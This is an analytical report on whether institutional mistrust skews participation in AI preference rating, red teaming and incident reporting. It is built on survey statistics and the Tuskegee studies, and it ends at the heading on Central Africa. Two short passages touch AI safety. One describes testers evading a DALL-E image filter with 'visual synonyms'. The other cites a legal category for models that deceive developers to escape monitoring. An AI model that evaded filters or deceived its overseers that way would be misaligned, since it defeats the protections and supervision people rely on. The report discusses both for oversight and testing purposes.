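# Institutional mistrust and who takes part in AI feedback and oversight

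## What people contribute to AI training and oversight, and how mistrust could keep them out

Companies that build AI systems, and the public bodies that supervise them, depend on people for information they cannot get from the systems alone. People compare a model's answers and mark the better one. They attack a model to learn how it fails, and they report the harm it does once it is in use. Taking part is largely voluntary, so the information comes from whoever hears of the opportunity, agrees and follows through. Someone who expects a company or a government office to treat them badly has a reason to stay away. If many such people stay away, developers and regulators will not learn from their judgements and experiences. The evidence on whether this happens is scattered across medicine, policing, survey research and AI.

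### Human feedback

Human feedback means people's ratings or comparisons of model outputs, which developers use to train or evaluate a model. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made ChatGPT possible. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: the developer trains a language model to follow instructions, collects people's preferences between answers, and then adjusts the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind.

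Many of the preferences come from annotators, whom a developer or an outside data company recruits to give feedback, usually for pay. An annotator typically talks with the model, sees two candidate answers and rates them on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The data company delivers the results to the developer in batches. Ordinary users also contribute when they choose between two answers a chatbot shows side by side or click a thumbs-up button. Some developers train on these clicks, and others use them only to check how their models compare.

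Developers use people's comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, r. The standard method, called Bradley-Terry, converts the scores of two answers into the probability that a person prefers A to B: P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points for A gives 0.88. For each recorded comparison, the training program applies a penalty equal to the negative natural log of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. With A ahead by 2 points, the penalty is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if the person chose B. The program makes many small adjustments to the reward model to reduce the penalty, which brings the scores into line with people's choices. The developer then trains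 the chatbot itself to produce answers that score highly.

The total penalty is calculated only from the comparisons people made, so anyone who made none has no effect on it. If ten annotators compare the same two answers and seven choose A, the penalty is smallest when the reward model gives A a 0.7 probability of being chosen, which means scoring it about 0.85 points higher than B. Among ten other people, only three might have chosen A, and the same procedure would then have favoured B.

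AI models now do much of this judging themselves. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more, and a model's at less than a cent. Leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Who took part also still matters when models do the judging. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) point out in *Position* that models learn from data that people produced and can reproduce the biases in people's responses.

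### Red teaming

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully in order to find its faults. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI has organised this work with outsiders since 2022. OpenAI's staff generally make the initial decisions about which risks to examine, and the company then looks for people who know those fields. It gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour when testing the language model GPT-4, and put more weight on misleading images and bias when testing the image generator DALL-E 3.

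A tester receives access to a version of the model, with or without its safeguards, and writes prompts meant to provoke a failure. The tester records each prompt with the output, the type of problem and a rating of the risk. Company staff review these records and decide whether an output breaks an existing policy and, if no policy applies, whether to write one.

Testers' findings can directly affect how a system is built. Testers of an early DALL-E system got past its filter for sexual images by using "visual synonyms", acceptable words for things that look like forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. Testers' prompts are also used to create automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate more prompts from them and checked whether the system refused or rewrote the forbidden requests. Software now carries out some of the attacks as well, but people still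 take part in the testing. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI used requests from human red teaming to compare GPT-6 Astra with the previous model.

### Incident reports

An incident report is a record of harm or near-harm involving an AI system, submitted by a person or an organisation. California has set up an official channel for reports about the most powerful ("frontier") models. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public may also report incidents through the same online portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.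 Under the law, a report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model.

Few events would qualify under this law. A person wrongly rejected by a hiring model, for example, would have nothing to report. The definition covers deaths and injuries that result from loss of control over a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term limited to single events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. It includes cases where a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

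The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. State officials can pass reports on to the Legislature, the governor or federal agencies, so a report changes a model only through what these readers decide to do. Outsiders cannot obtain the reports through public-records requests, and CalMatters (2025) noted that even legislators may receive versions without the details that companies call trade secrets. The office's first yearly summary to the Legislature is due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* describes the summary as covering incidents the office has reviewed, so it would apparently omit a citizen's report that the office chose not to review.

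### What institutional mistrust is

Institutional mistrust is the expectation that an organisation will act against one's interests or ignore them, whether or not that expectation is correct. People can mistrust an organisation but trust what it makes or practises, or the reverse. The National Academies' *Historical Roots of Medical Mistrust* (2025) includes a remark about Black Americans and medicine by Rueben Warren of the National Center for Bioethics in Research and Health Care: "it is not the science we distrust, it is the scientists". Similarly, someone might use an AI chatbot every day but never send its maker a complaint, because they expect the company to bury it. Someone else might think chatbots are unreliable but gladly help a company improve one. A survey question about trust in "AI" could easily misclassify both people.

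Lack of interest is different from mistrust. Eckman and colleagues observe that many people are not interested in labelling data for AI models. These people do not necessarily expect harm from the company and may just prefer to do other things. More pay or a shorter task might be enough to persuade them to take part, while a person who expects harm may first want to see the organisation behave differently.

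Mistrust can also be a sound judgement, and more trust is an improvement only where the organisation's conduct warrants it. Warren advised institutions to work at being trustworthy before asking for trust, and the medical historian Vanessa Northington Gamble makes a similar point in Science News' *Medical racism didn’t begin or end with the syphilis study at Tuskegee*: "Trust should be earned." If an organisation does intend to exploit its contributors, those who stay away are right to mistrust it, and a campaign that persuaded them to take part would leave them worse off.

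### Where people drop out

Some people are never invited to take part, and others do not know that they can. OpenAI selects its outside testers, and many annotators come from the panels of online labour platforms, which, as Eckman and colleagues note, do not reflect the US or world population. California's portal is open to everyone, but people who have never heard of it cannot use it. Both problems are forms of non-contact, which has little to do with what a person thinks of the organisation.

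Willingness matters only once people have been invited. Hesitancy means not taking part despite an invitation, because the expected drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Many of these drawbacks have nothing to do with mistrust. Red teamers, for example, have to think like attackers and handle harmful material, and Ahmad and colleagues warn of psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups. Mistrust adds to the expected drawbacks ("they will use this against me") or reduces the expected benefits ("nobody will read it").

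Rules and contracts can make people more or less willing to take part. California's law forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who disclose serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. In an arrangement similar to red teaming, organisations that assess OpenAI's unreleased models sign non-disclosure agreements and need the company's approval before they publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives confidentiality and factual accuracy as the reasons, and says that payment never depends on the result. Assessors might disagree about whether these terms are ordinary commercial caution or an attempt to silence them.

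People who agree to take part may still lack the knowledge to complete the task. A member of the public who reports an event to California has to explain why it meets a legal definition. Ahmad and colleagues expect red teaming to require more knowledge as models improve, because dangerous answers on advanced subjects are harder to recognise.

Organisations also ignore some of what people contribute. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that was never used in a final model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports researchers' concern that red teaming is sometimes done more for show than for protection, and Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* calls for OpenAI to be more open about how it acts on testers' findings. People whose contributions are ignored might well come to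 mistrust the organisation and decline to contribute again.

Mistrust mainly affects people's willingness to take part, so a group's low share among participants does not by itself show that the group is mistrustful. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people with something to report to an open portal. In the first group 500 people know about the portal, in the second only 250, and in both groups one in five of those people files a report. The first group sends 100 reports and the second 50. This is a participation gap, a difference between groups in the share of people who take part when all could, and mistrust contributes nothing to it. Advertising the portal, rather than apologizing, would close the gap. To detect mistrust, a researcher has to know who was invited and how they responded, or find an event that changed people's trust but not their access.

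### The syphilis study at Tuskegee

The standard example of an institution that earned mistrust is the US Public Health Service, which ran a syphilis study in Macon County, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972. It observed more than 600 Black men, about two-thirds of whom had syphilis, without their informed consent. Staff told the men they were receiving free treatment for "bad blood", a local term for several ailments. To record the effects of untreated syphilis, the Service concealed the diagnosis, withheld available treatments and followed the men until they died. The study ended after the Associated Press exposed it in 1972, and President Clinton apologised for it in 1997.

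Gamble calls it "overly simplistic and historically inaccurate" to single out this study as the source of Black Americans' mistrust of medicine. Doctors had experimented on enslaved people long before it, and unequal treatment continues. The study is still unusually useful for research on participation because the public learned of it at a known date, so researchers can compare how people behaved before and after.

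The argument that mistrust distorts what AI developers and regulators learn depends on four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Mistreatment breeds mistrust, among the people an institution has harmed and perhaps among others who see themselves in the victims.
2. Mistrust lowers participation, as opposed to merely making people take part with less goodwill.
3. Lower participation skews the data. This requires that the missing people would have given different ratings, found different faults or reported different harms.
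4. Some measures repair the damage, by changing what the institution does or how it asks.

No known study in AI traces every step from a past wrong to a missing rating or report, so the evidence for each claim has to come from whatever field has measured it.

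## Statistical theory: when missing participants distort the result

Lower participation skews the data when people's chance of taking part is linked to what they would have answered, and statisticians have formulas for the size of the distortion. Without such a link, missing people only make the estimates somewhat less precise.

### The nonresponse-bias formula

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a population of 100,000 prefers answer X to answer Y. Group A makes up 80% of the population and group B 20%. In A, 55% of people prefer X and 10% take part. In B, 25% prefer X and 5% take part, perhaps because more of its members mistrust the developer. Assume for now that within each group, people who prefer X are as likely to take part as people who prefer Y.

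True support for X is 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 25% = 49%, so a narrow majority prefers Y. The participants are 8,000 people from A, of whom 4,400 prefer X, and 1,000 from B, of whom 250 do. X therefore wins with the support of 4,650 of the 9,000 participants, or 51.7%.

The general formula for this error, which statisticians call nonresponse bias, is:

participants' mean − population mean = Cov(p, y) / p̄

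Here p is a person's probability of taking part, p̄ is the average of p, and y is the person's answer (1 for X, 0 for Y). The covariance, Cov(p, y), is the average of p × y minus the product of the averages of p and y. It is positive when people who answer X are, on average, more likely to take part than people who answer Y.

The formula holds because each person counts towards the participants' mean in proportion to p. On average and in large samples, that mean is therefore the population average of p × y divided by p̄. Subtracting the population mean of y leaves the covariance of p and y divided by p̄. In the example, the average of p × y is 0.8 × 0.10 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0465, and p̄ is 0.09. The covariance is 0.0465 − 0.09 × 0.49 = 0.0024. Dividing it by 0.09 gives 0.027, so support for X is 2.7 points higher among participants than in the population.

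A participation gap therefore doesn't distort the result on a question where the groups agree. If 49% of each group preferred X, the covariance would be zero and 49% of participants would prefer X, even with B taking part half as often. The same 9,000 people can thus be an accurate guide to one question but not to another. Low participation doesn't distort the result either, as long as it is equally low for everyone. Raising participation doesn't necessarily help. If the developer doubled both rates, to 20% and 10%, the covariance and the average participation rate would both double, so 51.7% of participants would still prefer X.

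Eckman and colleagues apply this reasoning to data for AI models. In their example, a keen cyclist who resents cars parked in bike lanes may be more willing to label photographs of possible violations, and also quicker to see a violation in them. They expect the problem to be worse for human feedback than for factual labels, because choosing between two chatbot answers is often a matter of opinion, and opinions vary more with who gives them.

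### Why a larger sample does not remove the bias

A developer might hope to overcome the problem by collecting far more data. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why this usually fails. He rewrote the error as a product of three factors:

participants' mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The first factor, ρ, is the correlation across the population between taking part (1 or 0) and the answer. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. The second factor depends only on f, the fraction of the population that took part. The third, σ, is the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how much they differ from person to person. The identity is exact however people came to be in the dataset, provided their recorded answers are true.

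In the example, σ is 0.50 and f is 0.09, which makes the second factor 3.18. An error of 0.027 implies a ρ of about 0.017. This correlation is enough to reverse the majority, although most researchers would dismiss one that small.

Random sampling works because it keeps ρ tiny. If a researcher picks people by lottery and all of them answer, ρ is typically around 1/√(N − 1), where N is the population size. Because ρ shrinks as the population grows, a random poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a city. When people decide for themselves whether to take part, nothing makes ρ shrink this way. Meng showed that the error, measured in the standard errors of a random sample of the same size, is then √(N − 1) × ρ. This comes to 5 standard errors for the population of 100,000, and 168 for a population of 100 million with the same participation rates.

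The participants overstate support for X by the same 2.7 points in both populations, but an unwary analyst would be more confident in the result when there are more participants. With 900 participants from a population of 10,000, the usual margin of error is about 3.3 points, so the analyst couldn't tell from a result of 51.7% which answer most people prefer. With 9,000 participants the margin is 1.1 points, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that most people prefer X. With 9 million it is 0.03 points. Meng named this growing confidence in a wrong result the Big Data Paradox.

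The effective sample size also measures the loss of accuracy. It is the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate estimate, roughly f/(1 − f) divided by ρ². It is about 350 for both the 9,000 participants and the 9 million.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed that all the polls in the final weeks together reached about 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. Data from a large election survey suggested that ρ was about −0.005 for Donald Trump's support. A correlation of that size arises if Trump's supporters are just 0.1 percentage points less likely to respond than other voters. It makes the 2.3 million answers about as informative as 400 from a random sample.

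Size does help once a dataset approaches the whole population, because √((1 − f)/f) then falls towards zero. Meng compared an administrative dataset covering 80% of a population with a random survey of 1% that had a 60% response rate. The administrative data give the better estimate unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. Developers who collect human feedback reach a far smaller share of the population than 80%.

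They also cannot calculate ρ from their own data, because it includes only people who took part. Measuring the bias requires an independent source for the true answer, and for most opinions there is none.

### The US vaccine surveys of 2021

In early 2021, several online surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses administered. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these surveys with the CDC's count.

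| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate of first-dose uptake, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a round | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a round | 4 points |

The official count also had flaws, such as delayed records, but even if it was off by 5%, the two large surveys were at least 14 and 11 points too high. At its worst, in April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The small survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The large surveys' errors also grew between January and May, so these surveys overstated how fast vaccination was rising as well as how many people were vaccinated. A developer comparing this year's ratings with last year's could make the same mistake by assuming that the bias stayed constant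 and therefore cancels out.

The surveys differed in how they found people. Facebook invited its active users. The Census Bureau drew from the roughly 81% of households for which it had an email address or mobile number. Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home. Only 21 people in one round, about 1%, were these offline members, but dropping them would have raised that round's estimate by half a percentage point. Small surveys were not always accurate, though. Of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked, two missed the official figure.

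Part of the Facebook survey's error came from its mix of respondents. Even after statistical adjustments, the survey under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. The Household Pulse adjusted for both education and race, but its vaccination estimate in late May was still more than ten points too high. Unless many respondents misreported their vaccinations, they must have been more likely to be vaccinated than people of the same race and education who did not respond.

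Some people may have avoided both the vaccine and a government survey because they mistrusted the government, but Bradley and colleagues did not test this. They mention political partisanship and rural residence as possible causes, neither of which the two large surveys adjusted for. They measured how badly self-selection can distort a very large dataset, but not how much of the distortion came from mistrust.

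### Reweighting and selection within a group

These surveys adjusted their results by reweighting, which means counting under-represented participants more heavily so that group shares match the population. In the example, B makes up 20% of the population but only 11.1% of the participants, so each participant from B receives a weight of 20/11.1 = 1.8. Each participant from A receives 80/88.9 = 0.9. Weighted support for X is 4,400 × 0.9 + 250 × 1.8 = 4,410 out of 9,000, or 49%, the same as support in the population.

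Reweighting succeeds here only because of the assumption that, within each group, the people who take part resemble those who do not. Mistrust could easily break it. Members of a group do not all have the same experience of an institution, and the ones who trust it least are probably the least likely to volunteer. Suppose that one fifth of B trusts the company and four fifths do not:

| Members of B | People | Take part | Participants | Prefer X | Participants who prefer X |
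|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 4,000 | 21% | 840 | 45% | 378 |
| Mistrustful | 16,000 | 1% | 160 | 20% | 32 |
| All of B | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 25% | 410 |

B's averages are the same as before: 5% take part and 25% prefer X. But trusting members now make up 84% of B's participants, and 41% of B's participants prefer X. Unweighted support in the whole sample is 4,810 out of 9,000, or 53.4%. Reweighting brings it to 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 41% = 52.2%, which still wrongly shows a majority for X. Reweighting corrects B's share of the sample, but B's participants still come mostly from its trusting fifth.

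Demographic quotas fail for the same reason. A developer could keep inviting members of B until they made up 20% of the participants. If the new recruits came forward in the same way as the earlier ones, 84% of them would again be trusting, and the result would again be 52.2%. A report could still truthfully state that the dataset matched the population on every recorded characteristic.

Reweighting can even increase the error. If 65% of the trusting fifth of B and 15% of the rest preferred X, the true share across B would still be 25%, but 57% of B's participants would prefer X. Giving B's participants more weight would move the overall estimate from 55.2% to 55.4%, slightly further from the truth.

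These numbers are deliberately extreme, with trusting members 21 times as likely to take part as mistrustful ones. If the rates were 9% and 4%, B's average participation would still be 5%, but reweighted support for X would be 49.8%, which is on the correct side of 50% and less than a point from the true figure. Selection within a group distorts the result more when mistrust divides the group more sharply, both in willingness to take part and in opinion. Whether mistrust does this in practice is an empirical question, but there is reason for caution. Dutz, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) report in *Nonrepresentativeness in Population Health Research* that, in a Chicago antibody study, reweighting by neighbourhood race and poverty did not make the unpaid and modestly paid participants representative.

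In principle, the developer could reweight by trust. Each mistrustful participant from B would get a weight of 9 and each trusting one a weight of 0.43, and the estimate would return to 49%. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting works only if the data include the characteristics that drive both participation and answers. Collectors of AI data seldom ask annotators whether they trust the company, and no census records how many people in each group do. The collectors would need a separate survey to find out, and mistrustful people may avoid that survey too. Some online workers also give false answers to demographic questions to protect their privacy.

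Even with perfect information about trust, 160 mistrustful participants would have to represent 16,000 people. The share of them who prefer X has a margin of error of about 6 points, and they may differ from mistrustful people who did not take part. If no mistrustful people had taken part, weighting could not correct for their absence.

### What a single reward model does with a minority

The error in the example changes which answer a reward model scores higher. A model that fits the 9,000 comparisons exactly scores X about 0.07 points above Y, while one that fits the whole population's preferences scores X 0.04 points below Y. A real reward model has to fit many prompts at once, so it will not match any single pair this precisely, but the direction of the error is the same.

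The next stage of training can make this small difference large. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard method ideally multiplies the chatbot's original probability of giving each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results, where r is the answer's score and β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If a chatbot at first gives X and Y equally often and β is 50, it ends up choosing X 97% of the time with the participants' scores and 12% of the time with the population's. Some developers also take a majority vote among annotators on each comparison before training, so a 51.7% preference for X enters the data as a plain win for X.

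Equal participation would remove this error, but it would not guarantee that the chatbot serves B. Suppose that on another question 70% of A and 10% of B prefer X, and both groups take part at 10%. The participants now represent the population perfectly, and 58% of them prefer X. The reward model scores X about 0.3 points higher, and with β at 50 the chatbot almost never gives Y, the answer that 90% of B wants. This happens because the reward model is designed without information about who is asking, so it must give each answer one score for everybody. Halpern and colleagues observe that this method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth.

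The method also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers, perhaps 80%, come from richer families and would mildly prefer other content. After training on their choices, the chatbot mentions the grant less, which helps most users a little but badly hurts the students who need the grant to afford college. If the change benefits each richer student by 1 unit and harms each poorer student by 10, the average effect is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, a net loss. The comparisons record only which option each person chose, so the reward model learns from an 80–20 split in favour of the change.

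With only two answers, pooling comparisons amounts to majority rule. With more than two, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model free to give each answer any score ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives. This ranking can differ from what a majority wants. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of the one-on-one comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. The paper concludes that a chatbot trained on these comparisons would lean towards red, although three of the five like blue best.

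The minority of two does well in that case, so pooling does not always work against minorities. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those that some people love and others reject. A minority may be content if its second choice is widely liked, but will probably lose if it needs something most people dislike or find useless, like the information about the Pell Grant.

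Asking what would happen if everybody took part helps distinguish a participation problem from a pooling problem. In the first example, the winner would change from X to Y, so the missing people caused the error. In the 70% and 10% example, X would still win. The Pell Grant story could involve both problems. If the chatbot is meant for all students, not just the company's current customers, poorer students are under-represented, but the chatbot could neglect them even with a representative sample.

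The remedies also differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, so that a developer can see where people disagree. Another option is to train a separate reward model for each group. Neither method recovers the opinions of people who did not take part. In the version of the example where B is divided by trust, a reward model trained only on B's participants would estimate that 41% of B prefers X, when the true figure is 25%.

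### When the data are reports of harm

A developer that invites people to give ratings knows how many did not answer. A lack of harm reports is harder to interpret, because most people who file no report have suffered no harm, and the office cannot distinguish them from harmed people who stayed silent because they expected it to ignore them.

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) worked out what an office can still infer from complaints when some people don't report. They consider a database of complaints about a single system, such as a loan-decision algorithm, and assume the office knows the make-up of the population that deals with it. The office wants to find groups that suffer more harm than average. The obvious sign is over-representation, measured as a group's share of the reports divided by its share of the population.

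Three quantities are needed to interpret that figure. For a group G, write P(report | G) for the number of reports per member and P(harm | G) for the share of members who suffer harm. Then:

- G's relative risk is P(harm | G) / P(harm), its rate of harm compared with the whole population's.
- G's report-to-incidence ratio is P(report | G) / P(harm | G), the number of reports per case of harm. It includes mistaken reports, so it equals the share of harms that people report only if nobody reports without having been harmed.
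- G's relative report-to-incidence ratio is its own ratio divided by the whole population's.

By Bayes' rule, G's share of the reports divided by its share of the population equals P(report | G) / P(report). By definition, P(report | G) is P(harm | G) times G's report-to-incidence ratio, and the same holds for the population as a whole. Substituting both gives:

over-representation = relative risk × relative report-to-incidence ratio

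An office sees only the left-hand side. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 5,000 of the 100,000 people in the example, including 2,000 members of B. B's rate of harm is then 10%, twice the overall 5%. The office receives reports of one in five wrongful rejections overall (1,000 reports), but only one in ten of those in B (200 reports). B therefore sends 20% of the reports, the same as its share of the population. Its over-representation is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so its share of reports looks normal.

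Proposition 3.2 of the paper shows when a group's over-representation in reports proves that it is harmed more often than average. Suppose group G's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the population's, and G's share of the reports is at least β times its share of the population, with β above 1. Then G's relative risk is at least β/b. If the office assumes that no group's ratio exceeds the average by more than 25%, b is 1.25. A group whose share of reports is 1.75 times its population share must then have a relative risk of at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, meaning it is harmed at least 40% more often than average.

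The guarantee protects the office only from raising a false alarm about a group that complains readily. If a flagged group reports less readily than average, its situation is even worse than the reports suggest. But a group that the office does not flag may suffer little harm, or it may report little of the harm it suffers. A group with half the average report-to-incidence ratio would have to suffer 3.5 times the average rate of harm to reach the 1.75 threshold.

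Dai and colleagues tested the method on two sets of real data. For one, they replayed a US database's reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With a threshold of 2, the method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, depending on the statistical test, and later research confirmed that young men faced a higher risk. But health professionals and manufacturers must report to the database, so it does not rely only on patients' willingness to come forward.

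The second test used records of US mortgage applications from 2019 and simulated complaints. In nearly every setting, the first group the method flagged really was worse off, in that lenders had turned down its financially healthy applicants about 1.5 to 2 times as often as average. The simulated chance of complaining depended at most on an applicant's finances, never directly on race, sex or age. The test therefore did not include a group that complains less than others in the same financial position, as a mistrustful group would be expected to do.

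An office that suspects such a group exists needs to know the group's reporting rate, but Dai and colleagues note that the office cannot work this out from reports alone. It also needs outside information, such as the duplicate reports of a single problem that researchers have used to study complaints to city services.

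## Natural experiments: what past medical abuse did to later cooperation

People mistreated by an institution may also be poorer or live further from a clinic, and either could keep them away regardless of mistrust. Economists have tried to separate these causes with natural experiments, which compare people more and less exposed to an event the researchers did not control. Three of these studies concern medical abuse: the syphilis study at Tuskegee, French campaigns against sleeping sickness in Central Africa, and a vaccination drive in Pakistan that the CIA used as a cover for espionage. They offer evidence on whether mistreatment causes mistrust and whether mistrust lowers participation, but they usually cannot separate the two effects, because researchers can observe abuse and later behaviour more easily than mistrust.

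### The Tuskegee disclosure

Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, examined whether older Black men saw doctors less after the press exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study in 1972. They expected the news to affect people more if they had more in common with the victims, poor Black men in Alabama, so they compared people by race, sex and distance from Tuskegee. They studied people aged 45 to 74, an age range when much medical care is preventive or for chronic illness and is easier to put off than treatment for an injury.

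Their method, called a triple difference, can be shown with invented figures for doctor visits per year:

| Group | Before 1972 | After 1972 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men near Tuskegee | 4.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| White men near Tuskegee | 4.5 | 4.9 | +0.4 |
| Black men far away | 4.5 | 4.7 | +0.2 |
| White men far away | 4.5 | 4.8 | +0.3 |

The change for Black men minus the change for white men is −0.9 near Tuskegee and −0.1 far from it, so the triple difference is −0.8 visits a year. Subtracting white men's change removes whatever affected all men in the area, such as a new hospital. Subtracting the difference far from Tuskegee removes whatever affected Black men across the country, such as a national programme that mainly helped them. The estimate would still be wrong if something else after 1972 had kept Black men in particular from seeing doctors, with a larger effect closer to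 Tuskegee. It would also miss part of the effect if the news discouraged Black men everywhere from seeing doctors, because the subtraction removes any drop they all shared.

Alsan and Wanamaker used actual distances instead of two zones, and compared Black men with Black women as well as with white men. Their data on visits come from a national health survey for 1969 to 1977. They left out veterans, whom they expected to react less to the news because they had already dealt with doctors during military service. Their death records run from 1968 to 1988.

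For each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee, Black men's contacts with doctors fell by 1.29 a year relative to white men's and by 0.97 relative to Black women's, a drop of 20–30% from the level before the disclosure. The drop came mainly from men with less education and income, who had more in common with the victims. Black men also became less likely to enter hospital but stayed longer when they did, which is consistent with waiting until an illness was serious. For each standard deviation, their death rates rose by about 3.6% relative to white men's and 7.1% relative to Black women's. Alsan and Wanamaker used these results to calculate that the disclosure had cut Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35% of the gap with white men in 1980. In the version they published in 2018, the estimated loss is up to 1.5 years.

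The direct evidence on mistrust is weaker. In 1998 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, asked people whether they trusted their doctor's judgement and whether they suspected the medical system would deny them treatment they needed. Black men who lived closer to Tuskegee were more mistrustful, even after Alsan and Wanamaker accounted for each person's general mistrust. But the survey took place 26 years after the 1972 disclosure, and without earlier answers nobody can tell whether Black men near Tuskegee already mistrusted doctors more before then.

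Mistrust may also have affected who answered the health survey. The US Public Health Service, which had run the syphilis study, sponsored the survey, although the Census Bureau did the interviews. Men who stopped seeing doctors out of mistrust may also have refused the interview, in which case visits fell by more than the survey measured.

### Objections to the Tuskegee findings

The effect of living near Tuskegee is hard to separate from the effect of living in the Deep South. Aaron Carroll objected in The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* that a circle around the town covers almost exactly that region, where Black people could have received worse care for any number of reasons. He also doubted Alsan and Wanamaker's suggestion that women reacted less because most already knew doctors from childbirth. He argued that a woman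 can have a baby and still mistrust medicine, and that Black men and women presumably told each other about their fears.

Alsan and Wanamaker had tested the regional explanation, and their results held when they used only Southern data and when they accounted for unemployment, imprisonment, and spending on Medicare and Medicaid. They found no such pattern when they compared white men with white women, or Black women with white women. They also reran the analysis with each of the other areas in their data in place of Tuskegee, and the estimates for Tuskegee were larger than 92% to 98% of the others. Worsening access to care also seems an unlikely explanation, because Southern hospitals had desegregated by July 1966, and the share of Black men aged 45 to 74 who had been in contact with a medical professional in the past year rose from 54% in 1963–64 to 64% in 1967–68.

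The figures on visits begin in 1969, only about three years before the disclosure. That period could easily be too short to show whether Black men near Tuskegee were already falling behind.

The design also depends on a theory of how people form beliefs about doctors, which Alsan and Wanamaker model mathematically in an appendix. They assume that everyone starts with the same trust, that contact with doctors in early adulthood raises it, and that the news from Tuskegee lowers it more among people who are closer to the victims. Distance stands for how strongly a man identified with the victims. The evidence for this is indirect. In a 1979 survey, 78% of Black men born in the South felt "very close" to poor Black people, compared with 60% of those born elsewhere. Yet the *New York Times*, the *Chicago Tribune* and the Black press all covered the story, so a man in Chicago could have been just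 as angry as a man in Alabama.

Kaestner (2024), in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, analysed the data himself and concluded that Alsan and Wanamaker had no credible evidence of a rise in Black men's deaths. He judged their theoretical assumptions unsupported and their empirical methods faulty, though he accepted that the experiment could plausibly have made Black people mistrust the medical profession.

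Econ Journal Watch (2024), which published Kaestner's critique, invited Alsan and Wanamaker to reply. In May 2026 they were still on the journal's *Sounds of Silence* list of people who had not answered their critics. Their silence is weak evidence for either side, because economists have no duty to answer a critique in another journal, and the same list includes Daron Acemoglu, George Akerlof and Alan Blinder. Kaestner offers his code on request, but his agreement with the National Center for Health Statistics forbids him to share the data, so anyone who wants to settle the matter must first get access to the data.

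The objections are strongest against the mortality estimate, because many things affect death rates and a loss of more than a year of life expectancy by 1980 is a large effect to attribute to missed appointments. The fall in visits is a simpler claim and more closely related to participation. But it relies on the same use of distance, so it should be treated as suggestive, not established.

### Forced treatment in Central Africa

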